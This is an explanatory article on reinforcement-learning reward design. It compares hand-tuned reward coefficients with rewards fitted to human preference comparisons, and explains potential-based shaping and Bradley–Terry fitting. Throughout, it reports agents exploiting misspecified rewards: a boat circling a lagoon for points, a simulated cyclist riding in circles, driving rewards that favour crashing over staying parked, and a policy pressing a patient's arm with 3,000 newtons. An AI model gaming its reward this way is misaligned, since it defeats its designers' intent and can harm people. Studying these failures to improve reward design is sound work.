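# Reward functions learned from human preferences compared with hand-tuned reward coefficients

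## What is reward shaping, and what do the coefficients do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, this might be its position and joint angles), chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

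Engineers often write a reward function as a weighted sum of measured quantities, train an agent, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. Another way is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit the weights to their answers. Whether fitted weights can replace hand-tuned ones depends a good deal on what purpose the hand-tuned weights served.

The total that the agent tries to maximise is the return:

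G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

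### Sparse rewards and shaped ones

For many tasks, the reward that most accurately represents the goal is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this a sparse reward. Suppose a delivery robot must pass ten junctions between a building's entrance and its destination. At each junction it turns left or right, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that doesn't know the route has to guess, so it succeeds about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Until the first success, every attempt earns 0, whether it failed at the first junction or the ninth.

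Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards, such as 0.1 for each correct turn the robot makes. If the robot repeats every turn that has earned a reward and guesses at the rest, it fails once per junction on average, so it gets through all ten junctions on about the eleventh attempt.

Agents trained without shaping rewards can get stuck. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a 9×9 grid where a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal. Across five runs, they had mostly stopped dying by the end of training, but they still ran out of time in 22% of episodes. In 88% of those episodes they never crossed the lava line, because they had learned to avoid lava but not where the gap was.

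### What a coefficient changes

A reward in the form of a weighted sum is a linear reward:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Each φ is a feature, a measured quantity such as whether the robot delivered the parcel, and each w is the coefficient that multiplies it. Suppose the delivery robot is on an open warehouse floor and gets +20 for delivering the parcel, −1 for each step, and a negative coefficient w for each wet cell it enters. One route to the loading bay takes 6 steps and crosses 2 wet cells, while the dry route takes 10 steps. Without discounting, the dry route returns 20 − 10 = 10 and the wet route returns 20 − 6 + 2w = 14 + 2w. The wet route is better when w = −1, because it returns 12, but worse when w = −3, because it returns 8. The best route changes at w = −2, and changing w without crossing that value doesn't affect the choice.

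Close the wet route and suppose that the robot is slow to find the bay. The engineer adds a fourth feature, "moved closer to the bay", with a positive coefficient. The robot can now deliver the parcel, or it can drive up to the last cell before the bay and shuttle back and forth there for ever, collecting the bonus on every second step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the returns are:

| Coefficient on "moved closer" | Return for delivering | Return for shuttling |
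|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | −45.9 |
| 2 | 27.8 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 37.4 | 62.3 |

Somewhere near 2.44 the shuttle becomes the better policy, and a perfectly trained robot stops delivering parcels. Nobody changed the +20.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

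Shaping can also go wrong without loops. A chess example in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. An agent that draws after taking the queen, both bishops and three pawns gets 1.2, while a quick win without captures gets only 1.

### The shaping terms that leave the goal alone

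Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. (The capital Φ has nothing to do with the features φ.) Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the other way round. They proved a converse too: a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy come out best, unless one knows something more about the environment.

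The reason is short. Add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third, and so on, until only the first and last terms remain. The first, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose its starting state. The last vanishes if the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, or if the task runs forever with γ below 1 and a bounded potential. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. In a set of slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely reaches the optimum.

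The condition that final states have zero potential is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, entering them is worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ respectively, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent prefers the state with no reward. Setting both potentials to zero removes the problem.

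If Φ for the warehouse robot is −3 times the distance to the bay, a step closer earns a bonus of roughly 3 and a step away earns roughly −3. These nearly cancel when the robot shuttles back and forth, and it still incurs the penalty for each step. Without any bonus, delivering returns 8.7 and shuttling forever returns −100. With the potential-based bonus, delivering returns 38.7 and shuttling returns −70. Both returns rise by exactly 30, which is −Φ at the start. Delivery would still win by the same margin if the 3 were replaced with 1 or 50.

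### Safe does not mean fast

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but an agent may never learn that policy in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two ways of shaping rewards with the straight-line distance to the goal. The first was a one-sided bonus, which rewarded agents for approaching the goal but didn't penalize them for retreating. With this bonus, none of 20 runs learned either of two grid tasks, and the agents looped in nearly every episode. Agents collected about 11 in bonuses in an episode that ran out of time, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. When the same distance was used as a potential, agents reached the goal in 97% of final test episodes on the grid with a wall and 61% on the grid with lava (10 runs each).

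But 61% is no improvement on the sparse reward, which reached 76% on the lava grid, and the difference is well within the noise between runs. Straight-line distance leads an agent up to the lava whether or not the lava has a gap there. A potential based on the shortest walkable path reached 93%. The evidence that agents learned faster with it than with the sparse reward was borderline in that experiment (p = 0.0499) and stronger in a repeat with agents that saw less of the grid (p = 0.007).

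The straight-line potential also raised early deaths from 23% of training episodes to 53%. The potential was negative everywhere except at final states, which included lava, so halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about +0.5, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. The bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total either way, as the theorem requires, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the bonus for a single step.

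Ng and colleagues recommended a potential close to the optimal value function, which is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as using Φ as the agent's initial estimate of how good each state is. On that reading, a bad potential slows learning because it gives the agent poor initial estimates.

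Later work has tried to extend the guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasises that the classical version covers a potential that stays fixed. Many current systems revise their shaping as they train. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, and in 2015 proposed a recipe for converting any reward into potential-based form. In 2022 another group showed that the recipe can still change the optimal policy.

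### Stating the goal and making it learnable

Most hand-made shaping terms don't have the potential form. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, note that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct terms, which reward the robot at every step for being in a certain state. Their reward for a simulated running humanoid has hand-set coefficients of 10 on matching the commanded speed, −100 on events such as tipping over or self-collision, −0.0001 on squared joint torque, and several more. They then added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m and tidy leg joints, once as direct rewards and once as potentials, with ten training runs for each version.

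The robots ran about equally well at the tuned coefficients whether the shaping terms were added directly or as potentials. With the direct height term, they ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m target, compared with 0.639 m when the term was a potential. The engineers had picked the target by hand to help the robots learn, but in direct form it became part of the task. When the engineers varied the shaping coefficients from a tenth of the tuned value to ten times it, large coefficients on the direct terms made the robots run worse in order to satisfy those terms. The upright-torso term did the most damage, since a running body banks and sways. The potential versions were far less sensitive to the coefficients.

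The experiment isn't a perfectly clean test of the theorem, because the engineers dropped the discount from the potential terms to keep training stable, which gives up strict invariance. Robots trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The leg term probably both helped the robots learn and added something the engineers wanted but had left out of the original reward.

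A coefficient in a hand-tuned reward can serve one of two purposes. It can specify what the designer wants, such as how many extra steps a dry floor is worth, or it can make the goal learnable, such as by rewarding a correct turn, which nobody values for its own sake. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal version of this split. The designer has a fixed objective, and the agent has a reward with adjustable parameters, which need not resemble that objective. The best parameters are those that lead the agent to score highest on the designer's objective.

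An engineer who tunes by hand sees only trained agents, so the same coefficients end up both expressing which outcomes are preferred and helping the agent learn, and nobody records which number is there for which reason. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the usual process as ad hoc trial and error. People who compare two finished deliveries can judge which one they prefer, but their answer doesn't show whether an untrained robot would ever find the delivery bay. Suppose the engineer's coefficient on "moved closer" is 2 and the one fitted to people's comparisons is 0. Both can be right, because rewarding movement towards the bay may help the robot learn even if people don't value that movement in itself. The fitted reward may rank deliveries exactly as people do and still train a robot that never makes one, so agreement with human judgements and the performance of the trained agent need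 separate tests.

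## How well do people set the coefficients by hand?

Learned rewards have to match hand-tuned ones, which people produce by repeatedly training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

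Testing each change to the coefficients requires a training run. On the small grid task in that paper, training a neural-network agent took 3 to 11 minutes. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) reports that training can take 12 to 72 hours after each change to the reward for a simulated human arm driven by muscles. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners who tuned eight coefficients for a simulated moon lander adjusted them 44 to 50 times on average. If each adjustment were followed by a training run, 50 adjustments to the simulated arm's reward would take 25 to 150 days. Engineers also rarely publish the rewards that failed, so the next team repeats much of the search.

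### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Eight teams told the reviewers how they had designed their reward. All had written a linear reward, then changed its coefficients or features by trial and error until the car drove well enough.

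Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem: the reward, the discount factor, what ends an episode and how long a time step lasts. These details change what a coefficient means. A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 per second if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but only 0.05 per second if it lasts two seconds.

To test the rewards themselves, Knox and colleagues imagined three drives. In one the car arrives, in another it stays parked, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank them in that order. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate the return of each drive, without discounting, and seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash above staying parked. Four of the nine look like this:

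| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City route in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City route, rewarded mainly for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first row shows how this happens. The CARLA reward gives 1 per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage by −0.00002. Knox and colleagues take damage to run from 0 to 1. The crashed car gets 500 for its half-kilometre and 3 for its speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and at most 0.00002 for the crash. The coefficient on damage would have to be below about −501 for parking to score higher.

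Arriving scores highest in every row, so a car that could drive perfectly would do the right thing under all of these rewards. But a car that might crash can do better by taking bad risks. Under the intersection reward, parking returns −1, and a car that gets across with probability p and otherwise crashes can expect 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.835, so setting off has the higher expected return even when the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 km. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, the break-even rate was one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The returns also depend on assumed routes and speeds, but the gaps are too wide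 for these details to matter.

One argument for small crash penalties is that if the penalty is too large, a car that can't drive yet may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raise the penalty towards its true value as the car improves. In the papers they examined, the same number was used both to get the car to learn and to define how bad a crash is. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping terms, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lane. Of the ten papers they studied closely, eight used shaping terms, and none of the eight separated them from the rest of the reward.

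### Thirty practitioners and four coefficients

Booth and colleagues gave 30 practitioners, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid task called Hungry-Thirsty. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. Over 200 steps, the agent scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

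The participants could have used the score as the reward, giving 0 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it isn't. Every available algorithm could learn from that, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 practitioners (53%) submitted a reward under which even a perfectly trained agent does the wrong thing in some layouts.

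One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. Thirst seemed worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. This ranks the four states sensibly, but the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, and the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever. There it collects 0.3 on most steps, whereas if it walks to the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 on every step back. Most participants (83%) weighed states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. People who compare two whole trajectories don't have to add up rewards in their heads, which is one reason to expect comparisons to help.

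### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can be correct in theory and still train well only with the algorithm the engineer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative in the setting where the engineer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

The researchers took 107 reward functions that participants had tried and trained agents on each with four algorithms. With one of these reward functions, agents averaged 232,055 points out of a possible million over ten runs using the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 using A2C. The researchers picked out this reward function because the gap was so large, so luck had probably inflated it. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

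They also compared the rankings of the 107 rewards under each pair of algorithms. The correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs and 0.25 for the sixth. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate of a single algorithm reordered a larger set of 5,196 rewards almost as much, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score averages ten runs and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

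The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was fairly low, about four extra points per 200-step episode, and participants who tried more rewards had more chances to discard one that met it. Some of the losses were large, though. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

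These results come from a single toy task and one-hour sessions, and an engineer with a month would presumably catch some of the mistakes. But real reward functions usually have more than four coefficients.

### Choosing between finished rewards

Recognising a good reward function might be easier than writing one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al. (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested this with 11 practitioners on the same Hungry-Thirsty task. Each participant studied 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert", then chose from pairs of finished reward functions the one that better matched the expert's preferences. The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward function outperformed agents trained on the other.

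When participants saw only the reward functions and the ranked videos, they chose successfully 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. The success rate rose to 93% when participants also saw each reward function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how well its ranking of the trajectories agrees with the expert's. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised the rate to 95%. The workload that participants reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 when they saw the score without the plot.

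The reported improvement is somewhat inflated because the study used a simulated expert. The researchers generated the ranking from the task's own scoring rule, then used the same rule to judge the trained agents. A real expert would make mistakes and need time to rank the trajectories, which the study didn't count. The 65% isn't a typical figure either, because the researchers picked awkward pairs, including rewards that rate states one at a time. Still, it is evidence against the idea that engineers can tell what a linear reward will do by reading it. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen."

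### Do more rounds help?

Some of the best evidence on longer searches comes from programs that automate the loop by having a language model propose rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such programs on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most of them trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. Gains shrank in later rounds, probably because those rounds mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum without changing its structure. Of 30 variations on the loop, only four clearly helped. Better coefficients can't always make up for poor features. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), retuning the coefficients did not always fix a poor reward.

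Revision didn't bring the programs' rewards closer to the benchmark's reference rewards, which the language models never saw. Across four programs and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance to the reference reward fell significantly in 1 of 40 cases and rose in 10. This measure ignores potential-based shaping, so harmless bonuses don't count as distance. Distance also had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents performed. Quite different rewards can therefore produce equally good agents, so a learned reward hasn't necessarily failed if it differs from an engineer's coefficients.

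The reference rewards have faults of their own. On a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, and human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. There were only two raters, and both had helped write the paper. But the researchers also scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place. These scored about as well, and no raters are needed to see that the movements are unnatural.

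### One environment at a time

Setting coefficients by hand is difficult partly because one set has to work in every environment, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people set the coefficients separately for each environment, then combined the sets by treating each one as evidence about the intended reward.

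The warehouse robot can take a 6-step route through two wet cells or a 10-step dry route. Any coefficient below −2 on wet cells makes it take the dry route, so an engineer who sets −5 has shown only that the right value is below −2. Suppose the dry route in a second warehouse takes 26 steps, and the engineer wants the robot to go through the wet cells there and sets −1. Any value above −10 would have done that. The engineer chose each value for only one warehouse, but together the two choices show that the right coefficient is between −10 and −2.

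Ratner and colleagues allow for mistakes by making this a matter of probability. If the true coefficients are w, the chance that a person enters the coefficients v is

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · R(v; w))

where R(v; w) is the return, measured with the true coefficients, of the route that the robot takes when it follows v. The number β expresses how reliable the person is. Bayes' rule turns the answers from all the environments into a probability for each possible w, and the robot plans with the average.

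People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk tested the method by setting coefficients with sliders, 30 of them on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Setting a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than setting one reward for all environments at once, and the resulting rewards lost 70% less of the achievable return in new environments. In follow-up studies on grids, the two methods performed about equally when every environment contained every feature, and the time saved was not significant with three, seven or nine environments instead of five.

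The participants had an easier job than an engineer, because the researchers showed them the route the robot should take. The robot also planned its route directly from the coefficients, so it had nothing to learn. The study therefore tests how well people can express a known goal, but not how well they set coefficients meant to help an agent learn.

### The case for tuning by hand

Hand tuning needs no labelled comparisons and lets engineers directly use what they know. An engineer who knows that a gripper must not press too hard can give the measured force a negative coefficient, whereas people comparing videos may never notice the force. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient. One policy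 for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It still scored well on the reference reward, so an engineer also has to think to penalise force.

The coefficients may not need to be very precise. Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies to see how a simulated arm responds to the coefficients on distance to the target, effort and completing the task. A fairly wide range worked, provided that the reward used the distance term to guide the movement, included a bonus to make the arm press the button, and left out the effort penalty unless the arm trembled. Guidelines like these let other engineers start closer to a reward that works.

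A linear reward is also easy to inspect and repair, even if its consequences are hard to foresee. The crash test takes a few lines of arithmetic, and when the CARLA reward fails it, a designer can correct the −0.00002 coefficient. The same test works on a neural-network reward, but a failure doesn't identify a single number to correct. A linear reward with learned coefficients is just as easy to inspect and repair, though as Knox and colleagues point out, somebody still has to choose the features.

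## How is a reward function fitted to human comparisons?

People usually compare behaviours while the agent is still training, because the behaviour worth asking about changes as the agent improves.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players with a loop that most later methods have kept. Their reward model was a neural network, but the steps are the same for a linear reward:

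1. Train the policy for a while on the current reward model.
2. Record what the agent does and cut the recordings into short segments, here clips of one to two seconds.
3. Choose pairs of segments.
4. Ask a person which segment in each pair is better. The person can pick either one, call them equally good, or say that they can't compare them.
5. Refit the reward model to all the answers so far and return to step 1.

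The steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while people compare segments. When a person judges two segments equally good, Christiano and colleagues give each half a vote, which pushes the two predicted returns closer together. They discard pairs that the person marks as impossible to compare.

At the start, no reward model is good enough to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues begin by collecting comparisons between clips of an untrained policy, then request comparisons less often as training continues. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) first reward their simulated drone for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first pairs of clips show some variety.

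Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training doesn't work well, because the reward model is then never trained on the behaviour of a more competent agent. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on the table-tennis game Pong, using synthetic comparisons, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

People needed a while to understand very short clips, but for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length at which the time was proportional. They also turned off the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, since an agent can learn part of the task from when its episodes end.

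### From answers to coefficients

Refitting requires a rule that connects returns to answers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R_A and R_B are the predicted returns of trajectories A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = σ(R_A − R_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal returns give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in a clip something happens.

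The fit looks for the reward function that makes the actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ [μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A)]

where the sum runs over all the pairs, and μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they called the two equal. A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the model gave the person's choice a probability of 95%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 3.0 if it gave 5%.

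For a linear reward this becomes simpler. Let x_A be the list of feature totals over trajectory A, such as 1 success and 5 steps, and let d = x_A − x_B. The return of A is w·x_A, so

P(A ≻ B) = σ(w·d)

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature differences as inputs and no constant term. One step of gradient descent on one pair, with learning rate η, is

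w ← w + η(μ − P(A ≻ B)) d

The coefficients move along the feature difference, and they move further the more the answer differed from the prediction.

### Two comparisons worked through

Take a reward with two features, success (1 or 0) and the number of steps. Start from w = (0, 0) with a learning rate of 1. In the first pair, the preferred trajectory succeeds in 5 steps and its rival fails in 3, so d = (1, 5) − (0, 3) = (1, 2). With both coefficients at zero the model predicts 50%, and the update is

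w = (0, 0) + (1 − 0.5)(1, 2) = (0.5, 1.0)

The reward now adds 1 for every extra step. The person presumably preferred the first trajectory because it succeeded, but it was also longer, and the fit rewards both differences. The coefficient on steps is larger than the one on success only because the trajectories differed by two steps and one success. An agent trained on this reward would delay success as long as possible. Asking people to compare the same two trajectories again wouldn't help, because every update from this pair is a multiple of (1, 2).

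In the second pair both trajectories succeed, and the person prefers the one that takes 4 steps to the one that takes 7. Now d = (0, −3) and w·d = −3, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of only 4.7%. The update is large:

w = (0.5, 1.0) + (1 − 0.047)(0, −3) ≈ (0.5, −1.86)

Steps now have a negative coefficient, as they should. The success coefficient hasn't moved, because both trajectories succeeded. But the correction has overshot, and the model now gets the first pair wrong. The fit therefore has to go through the data repeatedly:

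| After | Success | Steps | Probability of the person's choice, pair 1 | Probability of the person's choice, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| First update | 0.5 | 1.0 | 92% | 5% |
| Second update | 0.5 | −1.86 | 4% | 99.6% |
| Four passes through both pairs | 3.03 | −1.28 | 62% | 98% |

After four passes the reward ranks both pairs as the person did, but it still isn't a good reward. A success is worth 3.03/1.28 ≈ 2.4 steps, so failing in 3 steps scores higher than succeeding in 6. This is consistent with the two answers, which imply only that steps are bad and that a success is worth more than two of them. If the person also preferred a 20-step success to a 3-step failure, a success would have to be worth more than 17 steps.

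So the pairs that people compare determine which coefficients are learned accurately. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) write in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that the reward their method learns depends strongly on the environments and trajectories in the training data.

With only these two pairs, the loss also keeps falling as the coefficients grow, since larger coefficients make correct predictions more confident. Researchers deal with this by penalising large coefficients, capping their size or stopping the fit early.

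### What happens when people answer wrongly

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people often make mistakes when two clips have similar returns, but almost never when the returns are far apart. At a gap of 10, the model predicts one wrong answer in about 22,000. Real people misread a clip or click the wrong button more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

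Ties need an assumption as well. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, treat "about equal" as a third answer with its own probability, which depends on δ, the smallest difference a person can notice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R_A − R_B)))

P(equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

When δ = 1 and two trajectories have the same return, the probability of "about equal" is 46% and the probability of each other answer is 27%. If the returns differ by 5 instead, the probability of "about equal" falls to 1.6%. When δ = 0, that probability is always zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

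**No mistakes at all.** Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also use a method for answers without errors. It turns each answer into a constraint on w:

- w·d ≥ ε for each pair in which the person prefers A, where ε is a small positive margin (if the person prefers B, swap the two)
- w·d = 0 for each tie
- |w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ B, to keep the coefficients bounded

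This is a linear program, and standard software either finds coefficients that meet every constraint or reports that there are none. For the two pairs above, the constraints are w_success + 2w_steps ≥ ε and −3w_steps ≥ ε. Many sets of coefficients satisfy both, and the software returns one.

One mistaken answer can leave the program with no solution. If the person sees the second pair again and picks the 7-step success, no w satisfies both answers. Ties are even riskier, because someone who calls a 10-step success and a 2-step failure equal fixes the value of a success at exactly 8 steps, even if they only meant that they couldn't decide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest the method for comparisons that a language model labels, arguing that Bradley–Terry was meant to describe human errors. But language models also make errors, and a linear program cannot account for them.

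**Mistakes on a minority of answers.** Gradient descent can't directly maximise the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score for agreement with a person's ranking, because it jumps when a pair changes order and is flat everywhere else. Muslimani and colleagues smooth out the jumps with the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Their Soft-TAC loss is

L = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(R_A − R_B))

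where y is 1 if the person prefers A and −1 if they prefer B, and α sets how steep the curve is. The returns can be discounted. There is no value of y for a tie.

The difference from cross-entropy is how much each pair changes the coefficients. The table gives the number that multiplies d in an update, with α = 1. The gap is positive when the model's prediction matches the answer.

| Gap in predicted returns | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under Soft-TAC |
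|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

Under cross-entropy, the labels that the model gets most wrong pull hardest on the coefficients. Under Soft-TAC they hardly pull at all, so the fit in effect ignores labels that it can't reconcile with the rest. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with five items whose single feature runs from 0 to 4. Four labels favour the item with the higher value, and one wrongly favours 2 over 4. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label's downward pull on the coefficient stayed at about 1.5, roughly equal to the combined upward pull of the four correct labels. The two balance at a coefficient of about 0.53. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong label's pull fell to 0.0006 and the coefficient reached about 2.3.

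Any positive coefficient ranks the five items correctly, so the wrong label didn't change the ranking under either loss. It only made the coefficient smaller under cross-entropy. The smaller coefficient matters when engineers learn one or two coefficients and hold the rest fixed, as Muslimani and colleagues did in a racing game.

The fading pull can also leave a correct answer with almost no effect on the fit. In the two-feature example with Soft-TAC, the first comparison moves w to (1, 2). The model then scores the 7-step success 6 higher than the 4-step one, so the second comparison has a pull of only about 0.00002 and the reward for extra steps barely changes. The order of the updates causes this. If both comparisons go into a single update, w moves to (1, −1), and one more update ranks both pairs correctly.

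Muslimani and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC tolerates noisy labels under certain conditions. They assume that some reward function the model can represent fits all the true preferences, and that each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabeled. Then, with unlimited data and as α goes to infinity, the best reward function is the same under noisy labels as under clean ones. The chance of error can differ from pair to pair, so people may be much less reliable on close calls. But at infinite α the curve becomes a step with no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training needs a finite α. Muslimani and colleagues used α = 1, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

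**Mistakes where the reward model is unsure.** Merk and colleagues train several neural networks as an ensemble. At each time step, they treat the reward as a normal distribution whose mean is the networks' average prediction and whose standard deviation is the spread between them. Adding up the steps gives each trajectory a mean return m and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring A is

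P(A ≻ B) = C((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

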